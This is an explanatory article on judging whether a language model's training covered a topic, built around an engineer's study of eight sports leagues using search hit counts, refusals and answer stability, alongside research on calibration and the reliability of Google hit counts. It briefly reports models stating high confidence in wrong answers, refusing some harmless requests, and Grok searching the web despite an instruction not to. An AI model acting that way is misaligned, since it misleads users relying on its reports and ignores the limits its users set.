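# Detecting when a language model lacks training coverage of a topic: refusals, wrong answers and web counts as evidence

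## What training coverage means and what can stand in for it

Most of what a large language model can state about the world comes from the text it was trained on. *Training coverage* of a topic is how fully facts about it appeared in that text. Any large model has full coverage of the French Revolution but may have none of a small-town choir. For most topics in between, users usually cannot tell how much coverage a model has, and it can still give a fluent but false answer to a question outside its coverage.

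Users therefore rely on proxies, things they can observe in place of a quantity they can't. One is the *simple question test*, in which the user asks an easily checked question on the topic, with web search off, and sees whether the model answers. Another is the *hit count*, the number of results a search engine reports for the topic. An engineer used both in *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an informal study of eight sports leagues, of which the Finnish women's basketball league had the fewest search results. The winning team's score in the final game of that league's season ending in 2023 shows how much can go wrong between a fact appearing on the web and a model stating it.

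### How a model gets facts from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, describes how developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, then use it for *pretraining*. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another, so that the right token becomes slightly more likely next time. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts directly. If the finished model can produce the Finnish score, it is because sentences containing the score pushed the weights towards predicting it.

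*Post-training* turns this program, which only continues documents, into one that answers questions. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the replies they want. This adds some new facts, but it mainly changes the model's behaviour, which includes declining to answer.

Finally, developers build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. Anyone testing coverage has to turn off web access, because otherwise the reply may come from a page the system just fetched. Facts can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. The programmer Simon Willison published part of Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 on his weblog. That prompt includes a notice about export controls and other events later than the model's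 training data, so the model can answer questions about those events correctly with search off and no training coverage.

### Why outsiders cannot look it up

The direct way to find out whether the Finnish score was in the training text would be to search that text, which a few developers allow. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released reconstructions of the training data for the models it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025). The best-known commercial developers disclose far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Over the same period, the share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's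 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's minimum contents. Developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the Irish research group AIAL, lists 80 published summaries and 46 other models that seem to need one but for which the group could find none. The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Opus 5 both received a D+ for usefulness.

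Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 helps explain the low grade. It reports over 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but Anthropic gives types of site, such as technical documentation, reference sites and math sites, and endings such as .com and .org. These answers don't show whether the training text included a page of Finnish basketball results. A complete list of domains wouldn't show this either, because developers discard most of what they crawl.

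### From web page to spoken answer

A model can recall the Finnish score from its training only if someone published the score on a page, a crawler fetched the page, and the page survived filtering. The score must also appear often enough in the training data for the model to store it, the question must trigger recall, and post-training must allow the model to give the score as an answer.

The hit count measures only the start of this chain. It is a search engine's figure for pages on the web, and it doesn't show what any particular training set contains. It also misses text that reaches a model by other routes. Besides crawled pages, Anthropic lists licensed and private datasets, some users' conversations, synthetic text and "acquired physical texts" among the sources for Opus 5. A model could learn the score from a printed basketball yearbook even if no web page carried it.

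Some web pages are left out of the training data at the crawling stage. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the technical document published with a model) that its crawler follows robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may fetch, and does not access pages that require a password or a sign-in. If an owner allows search engines but blocks AI crawlers, a page can add to the hit count without being in Anthropic's crawl.

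Filtering removes far more. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl. Filters for spam, length, odd characters, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, left 9.7 billion. After a further selection by topic and quality, the final mix held about 3.15 billion web documents, or one in eighty of the original number. Much of this loss does not reduce coverage, because a copy adds no new facts. But the Finnish page could be removed at several points. The language filter keeps only documents that contain English, and other filters drop pages that are very short or have too few letters, which could exclude a bare table of results. Only 4.24 million of the pool's 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks contributed to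 the main pretraining mix.

Other developers use different filters. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small model built mainly for German. Its language filter kept 0.83% of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl release, and the whole pipeline kept 0.08%. A page in Finnish would fail that language filter too. Makers of multilingual models include many more languages, but they also decide which subjects deserve special care. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes curation designed to preserve valuable text on science, mathematics and code, and basketball results are unlikely to get the same treatment.

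Even when a page enters the training data, the model may not store what is on it. Each encounter with a sentence shifts the weights only a little, so the model may be unable to recall a game result that appears once among trillions of tokens. Repetition helps, but deduplication reduces it. If forty newspapers print the same agency report, the web hit count may rise by forty while the deduplicated text gains only one document. Forty reports written independently would all remain. Some developers later repeat documents with high quality scores on purpose, which further weakens the link between web counts and training text.

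*Encoding* is the storing of a fact in the model, and researchers can test for it without seeing inside. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, treat a fact as a statement that joins two entities, for instance a game and its score. They give the model the source text, cut off just before the second entity, and either let the model continue or put a question at that point. For each prompt q they collect eight replies and compute a grade

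g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct replies and i the number of incorrect ones. Replies that attempt no answer count in neither. The model encodes the fact if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two prompts. A model that fails on both may still have had the page in its training data, since text can pass through training without leaving a retrievable trace.

*Recall* is producing an encoded fact in answer to an ordinary question, without the surrounding text as a prompt. Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard here, counting a fact as known only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four of their questions, two phrasings in each direction. Direction matters because a model may name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. Similarly, a model might complete a Finnish match report with the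 right score but get it wrong when asked for the score without the report. Even the strongest models store many facts that they do not recall.

A *refusal* is any reply in which the model declines to answer, whatever the reason. It is an *abstention* if the reply is some form of "I don't know", and a *policy refusal* if it comes from rules or training about what the model should discuss. A *hallucination* is a false statement presented as fact. Users often get one when the model has nothing stored and does not abstain.

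Policy refusals have little to do with coverage. Questions about pathogens or computer intrusion often trigger them, while a question about a basketball score seldom does. Models also refuse some harmless requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection's model complied with 81.5% of harmless requests in safety tests. Separate filters around Fable 5.1 can also block a conversation or pass it to a less capable model, and in its tests Anthropic had biology questions fall back to Opus 5. A user who probes Fable 5.1 on a sensitive biological topic may therefore be measuring a different model's coverage.

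The simple question test measures the model's output, the last step in this chain. A correct, specific answer is good evidence that every step succeeded, provided the answer was hard to guess and the system prompt did not supply it. A refusal is evidence that some step failed, but it doesn't show which one. Users sometimes also check *stability*, which is how little the answers vary when they repeat a question in fresh conversations. Stability is also measured from the output, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

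### A topic, a fact and a date

Training text can cover a topic without covering every fact within it. It may contain a good deal about Finnish women's basketball, such as the names of the clubs and a list of champions, but not the score of one game. Refusing to give that score would be correct, but it would make coverage of the league look worse than it is. Conversely, the only thing about the league in the data may be a single game that foreign newspapers happened to report, and a right answer about that game would make coverage look much better than it is. Several questions of differing obscurity are therefore a safer guide than one. For these intermediate cases, *training density*, the amount of training text close to a given question, is a more useful idea than coverage because it is a matter of degree.

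The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model as a whole has little or no training data. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but their training data may still lack the final score of a season that ended in 2023.

A training cutoff is also less sharp than a single date. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, but the sports league study used May 2025. The datasets used to train Opus 5 end at various dates, and Anthropic was still collecting some of the data in July 2026, the month the model was released. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data probably contains less material about the last months before any cutoff. A test of whether a model covers a topic should use events from well before the cutoff, because otherwise a refusal may mean only that the event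 was too recent.

### Reading an answer or a refusal

Setting coverage of a fact against the model's reply gives four cases.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Training text contained the fact** | The reply points the right way: there was coverage, though the answer may still be wrong | *Refusing a covered fact*: the model did not store it, did not recall it, or followed a rule against discussing it |
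| **Training text lacked the fact** | *Answering an uncovered fact*: usually a hallucination, now and then a lucky guess or a sound inference from other facts | The reply points the right way: the model abstains |

How strongly a refusal suggests missing coverage depends on how often the model refuses questions on uncovered facts compared with covered ones. As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses 60% of questions on uncovered facts and 20% of questions on covered ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the fact was missing by 0.6/0.2, or 3, so even odds become a 75% chance. An answer multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.8, or one half, so even odds become a chance of about 33%. If a model never refuses, the mere fact that it answered provides no evidence about coverage.

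These rates vary between models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without web search, and graders marked each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less, which contributed to more right answers but also more wrong ones. A user who has learned to interpret one model's refusals therefore cannot assume that another model's refusals mean the same thing.

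Which error does more damage depends on why someone wants to know about coverage. For an engineer deciding whether to trust a model on a specialised subject, the worse error is an answer about a fact the training didn't cover, since a confident invention looks just like knowledge. People who build tests of AI models hope their questions and answers were not in the training text, because if they were, a high score may show memory instead of ability. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so outsiders have to probe for the overlap themselves. For them the worse error is a refusal on a covered fact, because a leaked test looks clean when the model declines to reproduce a question it was trained on.

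## A user's test of both proxies on eight sports leagues

An aerospace engineer who posts on the forum LessWrong as Jadair wrote *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. Jadair wanted to work out when a language model's answer is safe to use where a small error can be catastrophic. Training coverage mattered because Jadair suspected that answers go wrong most often on topics with little training text.

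### The framework behind the test

In an essay posted at the end of 2025, the engineer compared language models with the models aerospace engineers use to predict how a wing or rocket engine will behave. Engineers call such a model *anchored* when they have checked it against real tests and know the limits within which it holds. An aerodynamic model might be accurate to 5% at the speeds and angles tested in a wind tunnel and unreliable beyond them, whereas a language model comes with no stated limits.

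The essay proposed three measures. The first is training *density*. The second, *range and proximity*, describes whether a question falls within what the training text covers and how close the nearest text is. The third, *stability*, is how little the answer changes when the wording or the underlying data change slightly. Each measure would be a percentage, and the product of the three would be the overall confidence. As an illustration, for a user asking whether their symptoms mean Lyme disease, the essay suggested 95% for density, 25% for range and proximity, and 50% for stability, which multiply to about 12%. The engineer acknowledged that multiplying the measures treats them as independent when they are surely related, since thin training text would probably lower all three.

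The essay expressed the hope that developers would publish such measures. Since they don't, the 2026 study replaced each one with something a user can observe. It used the hit count as a proxy for density, the simple question test for range and proximity, and repetition of an identical question for stability.

### Two questions, four models

Of the eight leagues, the National Football League (NFL) had the most Google results and the Finnish women's basketball league had the fewest. To get each count, the engineer searched for the league's name followed by 2023, using a private browser window so that past searches would not affect the result. The engineer started with ten leagues but dropped two after failing to verify the correct answers by hand, which may have removed the least documented leagues.

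The hard question was how many hours of playing time the league's season ending in 2023 had in total, including playoffs but not overtime. The engineer chose it because no website readily gives the figure, so a model has to multiply the number of games by the standard length of a game, excluding intermissions and commercials. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast each answered five times per league with web search on. The engineer then repeated the whole test, for a total of 320 answers. The engineer asked each question in a new conversation with the product's memory feature off, because memory had made the answers artificially consistent. In the prompt, the engineer also asked the model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%.

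The simple question was how many points the winning team scored in the league's final game. Each model answered it with search off for five different years, including 2025, again in two runs. That made another 320 questions.

For an answer x and a true value t, the engineer defined

accuracy = 1 − |x − t| / t,

so an answer 30% too low scores 70%. For five answers with mean m and standard deviation s (a measure of their spread),

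stability = 1 − s / m.

Each combination of league, model and run gave one data point, with an average accuracy and a stability, for a total of 64.

### Hit counts, refusals and stability

Of the 320 hard answers, 93% were more than 90% accurate and 79% were more than 98% accurate, so the proxies had few serious errors to predict.

The engineer compared accuracy with hit counts only for Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning that Google's counts might be especially relevant to Google's model. Gemini was highly accurate on leagues with more than about 50 million results and much less accurate on those with fewer. The three leagues with the fewest results had the lowest average accuracy. The engineer treated the threshold as a rough first approximation and expected it to vary with topic and model. It is best read as the point where these eight leagues happened to divide, and search engines' totals are unreliable.

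The other comparisons used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line drawn against the other accounts for.

| Compared with average accuracy on the hard question | Data points | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 64 | 0.02 |
| Stability, Gemini 3 Flash only | 16 | 0.99 |
| Stability, all four models | 64 | 0.94 |
| Stability, without points where the model refused the simple question | 52 | 0.995 |

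The five points farthest from the stability trend all came from the Finnish league and the Swedish hockey league. In four of them, the answers were more consistent than accurate. For some of these points, the model had neither learned nor looked up the number of games, and its guesses were all too high.

Gemini 3 Flash never refused the simple question for a season inside its training window, even for leagues whose scores it consistently got wrong. For seasons after the cutoff, it answered 69% of the time, compared with 31% for Grok, 13% for Opus and 0% for ChatGPT-5-mini. One of those Gemini answers was correct, but the same reply gave the wrong losing team and series result, so the engineer attributed the correct answer to luck. Grok searched the web for three of its 2025 answers despite an instruction not to.

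No model produced a correct final score for the Finnish league. In five of the eight runs the model refused for every year, and in the other three all its answers were wrong.

The engineer's original procedure began with the hit count. Readers commented that it added little to the simple question test, and the engineer removed it, writing that the simple question seemed a much better indicator in this dataset. The results support the readers' point better than the engineer's. The three leagues with the fewest hits received 80% of all refusals inside the training windows, compared with the 37.5% expected from an even spread. Since both proxies identified the same leagues, the data can hardly show which is better. One clear advantage of the simple question is that it can give different results for different models, while a league's hit count is the same for all of them.

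The final procedure has two steps. With search off, the user first asks several simple questions on the topic. If the model refuses to answer, the user stops using it for that topic. Otherwise, the user turns search on, asks the hard question five times in fresh conversations, and trusts the answer to the extent that the five replies agree.

### Why self-reported confidence failed here

The worst case of misplaced confidence came from the Finnish league, where Gemini stated 90% confidence in an answer that was off by almost 30%. It stated at least as much confidence in each of its other outlying answers. Other researchers have found stated confidence more informative than an R² of 0.02 suggests, including for two of the same models.

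ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the probabilities by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options with an honest 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and GPT-5 Mini 0.131. Opus was right 76% of the time, so if it had stated 76% for every question it would have scored about 0.18. Its actual score was much lower because it gave higher probabilities to the answers that were right. Some of this was easy, since a quarter of the questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing.

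Web search probably explains part of the contrast. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured a small model's average confidence on questions it got wrong. On one set of factual questions, this confidence rose from 88% without search to 90% when a prompt gave the model a search tool, and to 95% after the model was trained to use the tool. The researchers attribute the rise to noisy search results, which make a model more certain without making it right. On mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell when the model had a tool for running code. The league study collected confidence on the hard questions with search on and on the simple questions with search off, but the engineer did not use the figures for the simple questions.

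Even when a model overstates its confidence, the percentages it gives can help a user decide which answers to check first. The two web-searching models in *BrowseConf* (2025) were right at most 53% of the time when they stated 90–94% confidence. But their accuracy was close to zero when they stated less than 70%, and more than double their average when they stated over 95%.

The problem persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its stated confidence when the evidence was easy to find. Predicting success on hard problems is even harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures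 in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It estimated a 62% chance of success on average and settled 10 of them.

### The consistency hypothesis

The engineer expected stability to work because of the *consistency hypothesis*, the assumption that a model's right answers resemble one another more than its wrong ones do. The intuition is that a question usually has one right answer but many possible wrong ones. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turns this assumption into three testable statements, all about several answers to the same question.

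The first is that a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is to the correct ones. The second is that correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other. You can only use these two if you already know which answers are correct. The third avoids this by comparing each answer with all the others, right or wrong. If s(j, k) is the similarity of answers j and k on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of s(j, k) over the other answers k should be higher when j is correct. A user can score any answer by its average similarity to the rest.

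Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets covering question answering, summarising documents and writing database queries. They drew 30 answers per question from open models such as Granite 13B and Llama 2 70B, at six settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. All three statements held on average in every dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, average similarity, used as a measure of confidence, was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

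That is a useful signal, but much weaker than the near-perfect line in the league study. Xiao and colleagues also did not sort questions by how much training text covered them, so they did not test the engineer's proposal that the hypothesis holds only for covered topics. They found the hypothesis weaker in models with extra training for a specific task, possibly because those models' mistakes vary less. Mixing temperatures strengthened it, but a user of a chat product repeats a question at whatever setting the developer has chosen.

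*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) tested models by asking them the same short factual question 100 times. For every model, the more often an answer came up, the more likely it was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, how often an answer came up roughly matched how likely it was to be correct, so an answer it gave 70% of the time was right about 70% of the time.

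### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Accuracy and stability in the league study are both calculated from the same five answers, so they are related regardless of the model's training data. The table shows invented sets of answers to a question whose true answer is 100.

| Five answers | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 70 | 94% | 86% |
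| 100, 100, 100, 100, 300 | 60% | 36% |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 100 | 76% | 82% |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70% | 100% |

In the second row, the mean is 94 and the standard deviation is about 13.4, so stability is 1 − 13.4/94, or 86%. The single outlier lowers both measures. If four answers are right and the fifth is too low by a fraction d, accuracy falls by d/5 and stability by roughly d/√5, about 2.2 times as much. For modest errors, every such set lies close to the same straight line, whatever caused the error, so a high R² follows almost automatically when most sets are entirely correct and most of the rest contain one wrong answer.

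The league study contains at least two clear cases of this. For the NFL, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok each counted the whole length of the games instead of the playing time in one answer out of five. An NFL game has an hour of play and lasts about three, so these sets may have looked something like the third row. The engineer describes the two resulting points as much lower in both accuracy and stability than all the others. Points that far from the rest strongly influence a fitted line. But these two came from misreading the question about the best-covered of the eight leagues, so they are evidence about reading and arithmetic, and hardly at all about coverage.

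In the last two rows, stability is high even though most or all of the answers are wrong. With four wrong answers and one right one, stability is still 82%, and the score based on average similarity would mark the correct answer as the suspicious one. With five identical wrong answers, stability is 100%. The Finnish and Swedish outliers were milder cases of the same problem.

Identical wrong answers are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That rate would not carry over to basketball scores, because these were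 multiple-choice questions that required reasoning, and some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain answer positions. But the study does show that a correlation as strong as the engineer's does not hold for language models in general.

The same weakness appears with factual questions. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into "ghosts", which repeat the same wrong answer, and "flickering" ones, which change from sample to sample. Ghosts were harder to detect in four models tested on three sets of factual questions. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that existing detection methods pick up consistency rather than correctness. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Position* of most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty.

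One remedy is to ask a different model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when a model gives the same answer repeatedly, other models' answers differ from it more if it is wrong. A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions that both got wrong.

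Five repetitions can also miss an unstable answer. The engineer noticed that with only four, Gemini's outliers in the Finnish league might not have appeared. If a model gives a wrong answer at random one time in five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five answers will be right. That set would score 100% on both measures and fall exactly on the trend line, even though the next answer would still have a one in five chance of being wrong.

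### Coverage or findability

The models had web search on for the hard questions, so those questions did not directly test what the models had learned in training. Hit counts may have tracked accuracy only because a league with more web pages is easier to look up, though the engineer regards the result as consistent with research by Kandpal and colleagues and by Kirchenbauer and colleagues linking accuracy to the density of training text.

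Search can greatly improve accuracy even on facts that a model could have learned. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked models 783 questions about facts from before their knowledge cutoffs. GPT-5-mini, which was also in the league study, answered 52% correctly with search off and 85% with search on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73% to 87%.

Search affects stability too. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search tool Reddit Answers, found that repeating a query usually returned either the same sources or substantially different ones. In small communities, the tool produced nearly identical text 74.8% of the time when the sources were the same and 0.01% of the time when they were different. Five matching answers about Finnish basketball might only mean that the search returned the same page five times. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that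 turning search on made answers less consistent in three of four comparisons and more consistent in the fourth, so a user cannot apply a simple correction for its effect.

Coverage affects the final result through the filter, which raised R² from 0.94 to 0.995 by removing 12 points. The engineer argues that a refusal shows the topic was missing from training, so the answers depend on search results and no longer vary as the consistency hypothesis predicts. Gemini's results count against this. Gemini answered every simple question inside its training window, so the filter removed none of its points. The scores it gave for the Finnish league were all wrong, so they give no sign that its training covered the league, yet its answers to the hard question about that league followed the trend closely. If missing coverage breaks the link between stability and accuracy, those points should have been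 further from the trend.

The engineer allows for this, suggesting that a wrong answer may mean the model saw some related training data. That is plausible for a model that often refuses, but a wrong score from a model that always answers isn't evidence of this. The filter may instead have worked because the other three models tended to refuse on obscure leagues, where the number of games was also hard to find online and the models fell back on the same guess.

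A final score is a much narrower fact than a league, so the filter could also discard a model that knows how many teams played and how the playoffs worked, which are the facts the hard question depends on. In one run, ChatGPT-5-mini struggled to give the right NFL score for any year, usually giving the score of the following year's game instead, and it never got 2023 right even when the engineer repeated the question several times. Missing coverage is very unlikely to be the reason a model fails to recall a Super Bowl. Asking how many teams were in the league would have been closer to what the hard question needed.

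### What the test half tested

The engineer developed the procedure on 32 points and checked it on 32 more. A trend line fitted to the first half predicted average accuracy in the second to within 3.6% at worst and 0.3% on average. The second half consisted of new runs of Opus and ChatGPT-5-mini and two runs of Grok, which was not in the first half. Because both halves used the same eight leagues and the same questions, the check shows that the pattern recurs when someone repeats the exercise and extends to one more model. It does not show that the pattern would hold for other sports, such as cricket, or for more distant subjects, such as metallurgy. Small average errors were also likely because most answers were nearly perfect.

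Despite the R² of 0.995, the engineer calls the work exploratory and "hypothesis-generating, not hypothesis-confirming". The engineer warns that a standard deviation based on five answers is very sensitive to outliers, that the formulas are oversimplified and apply only to numerical answers, and that consistent wrong answers are a dangerous failure. For answers in words, the engineer suggests *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's replies differ in meaning.

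A stronger test would use new topics and calculate stability from one set of answers and accuracy from another, so that a single stray answer could not lower both. It would include the hard questions with search off as well as on, to separate the model's learned knowledge from search results. It would also need some topics known to be in the training text, because the league study does not show whether the Finnish scores were in it.

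## Search hit counts and other outside measures of how much is written

In the league study, Gemini's accuracy dropped for leagues with fewer than about 50 million Google results. Such a threshold is useful only if Google's displayed count is close to the real number of pages and the number of pages is a reasonable indicator of the amount of training text. Researchers have tested the first assumption for more than twenty years, largely because linguists used search engines as a free substitute for large collections of text.

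### How a search engine arrives at the figure

A search engine keeps an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Search Engine Index Size* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2015) explains why the engine estimates the number of matching pages instead of counting them all. The index is too large for one machine, so the engine splits it across many servers, some of which may be busy or out of date. The engine also sorts pages in advance, best first, and checks them one at a time against all the words in the query. Once it has found enough matches, say 1,000, it stops and estimates the total from the share of the list it has checked. If it found 1,000 matches in the first 1% of the list, it might report 100,000. The pages it checked are the highest-quality ones, so they are not a random sample of the list.

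Some of the estimated total may also come from pages the engine has never visited. According to *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019), engines can learn of such pages from the text of links to them. Google has had little reason to improve the estimate. Language Log's *Climategate, Tiger, and Google hit counts* (2009) quotes Peter Norvig, then the company's director of search quality, as saying that only reporters and computational linguists care whether it is precise.

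### How wrong the figure can be

On 1 January 2015, the computer scientist Ernest Davis searched Google for the exact phrase "it is you who are mad". Google reported about 2,840,000 results but listed only 40, as Davis (2015) describes in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*. Eighteen days later, Google reported 119,000 results for the same search and listed 28. When Davis asked Google to include the similar pages it had left out, the reported count rose to 2,760,000 and the list grew to 50.

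The short list does not give the true number of pages either. Thelwall (2008), in *Quantitative Comparisons of Search Engine Results*, notes that the major engines returned at most 1,000 results per query and removed pages that looked alike, using quick methods that often made mistakes. So the phrase may have been on many more than 50 pages, but a user cannot tell how many. The announced figure can also change as the user moves through the list. Font-Julian, Ontalba-Ruipérez and Orduña-Malea (2018) searched for the websites of 100 Spanish rare disease associations and found that both Google and Bing gave different counts on the first and last pages of results.

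Counts also change from day to day. For *Googleology is Bad Science*, Kilgarriff (2007) repeated 30 queries a day later. Nine counts differed by more than 10%, and six differed by a factor of two. Kilgarriff attributes this to repeated queries going to different computers, which are at different points in the update cycle.

Van den Bosch and colleagues tracked such changes for almost nine years by sending the same 28 words to Google and Bing every day. They estimated the size of each engine's index by dividing a word's hit count by the share of pages containing that word in a fixed collection of about 530,000 web pages. For example, if a word appears on half the pages in the collection and the engine reports 1 million hits, the estimated index size is 2 million pages. This method put Google's index at 1.96 billion pages on 24 November 2014 and 45.7 billion on 5 January 2015, a 23-fold increase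 in six weeks that growth of the web can't explain. Of 24 changes that Google announced to its systems over the nine years, 20 coincided with a sudden jump in the estimate.

*Investigation of the accuracy of search engine hit counts* (Uyar, 2009) found that counts for single words were nearly twice as accurate as those for queries of several words, according to the summary by van den Bosch and colleagues. The league study used queries of several words. In 2009, Google's estimates could also be logically inconsistent. Language Log got 30 million results for "climategate" and 164 million after adding "news" and "global", although every page with all three words also contains the first. Google seems to have largely fixed this kind of error since. Davis could not reproduce it in 2015, but still found large differences between counts for the same query at different times.

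Language Log suggested a way to compare two names without relying on estimated hit counts. The user adds the same unrelated words, such as "cumin" and "hammer", to both searches until each returns fewer than about 700 pages, and then compares the number of pages actually listed. Five such pairs of words gave between 1.4 and 4.2 times as many pages for Tiger Woods as for the baseball player Barry Bonds. Four of the five ratios were below 2, so the method is steadier than the estimated hit counts, but a user would need to try several pairs to notice an outlier.

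### Why the counts still track real frequencies

Researchers who use hit counts in bulk are more positive about them. Thelwall, a leading figure in webometrics (the quantitative study of the web), summarized the field's findings in a message to a mailing list, writing that individual counts contain anomalies but on average tend to reflect real differences.

Keller and Lapata (2003), in *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams*, provide some of the best evidence that web hit counts reflect how often a phrase is written. They took 270 two-word combinations, such as "guilty verdict", from the British National Corpus, a balanced 100-million-word collection, and added up the hit counts for each combination's grammatical forms. The logarithms of the Google and corpus counts had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85, depending on the type of combination. Against a collection of American news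 text, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.79 for the Google counts and 0.67 to 0.81 for the British corpus counts. So the web counts agreed with each corpus about as well as the two corpora agreed with each other.

In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) ran the test most relevant to training coverage, comparing Google hit counts for phrases that name people and things with how often the phrases occur in real training datasets. The rank correlation was between 0.95 and 0.96 for each of four large datasets (C4, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma), but only 0.58 for BookCorpus, a much smaller dataset in which many of the phrases never occur.

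These correlations look hard to square with counts that double overnight, but the two are compatible. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true counts, measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and ε the standard deviation of the engine's errors on the same scale. If the errors are independent of the true counts, the correlation between estimated and true counts is

r = σ / √(σ² + ε²).

Keller and Lapata's Google counts had a standard deviation of a little over 1 on this scale, so σ is about 1. If a typical count is wrong by a factor of two, the error is about 0.3 and r = 1/√1.09, or 0.96. If the topics also differ by only about a factor of two, σ is 0.3 as well and r drops to 0.71. Hit counts can therefore separate a topic with a million pages from one with a thousand, but not one with 40 million from one with 60 million.

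The phrases in Deshmukh and colleagues' test ranged from "the film" to "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force". Phrases averaged 11.6 tokens in the group with the fewest hits and 1.2 in the group with the most. Long phrases are rare everywhere, so a measure that did little more than separate short phrases from long ones would rank the test phrases quite well. Length also affects the correlation of 0.72 to 0.90 they found between hit counts and the probability that three small models gave to each phrase when it was missing from a sentence. That probability is a product with one factor for each token, so it tends to shrink as the phrase gets longer. Eight sports leagues are a much harder test because their names are all just a few words long.

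### Getting a count from Google in 2026

For decades Google printed the number of results at the top of the page. In 2024 it moved the number into the "Tools" menu. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024) reports that Danny Sullivan, Google's search spokesman, said the number distracts ordinary users, that it does not necessarily measure a term's popularity, and that counts are "really broad estimates". Google had by then also tested pages with no count at all. *Google Search Tests Moving About Results Count Within Tools Menu* (2025) reports that the count was still in the Tools menu in a version Google tested in May 2025, and the league study's engineer collected counts for work published in 2026.

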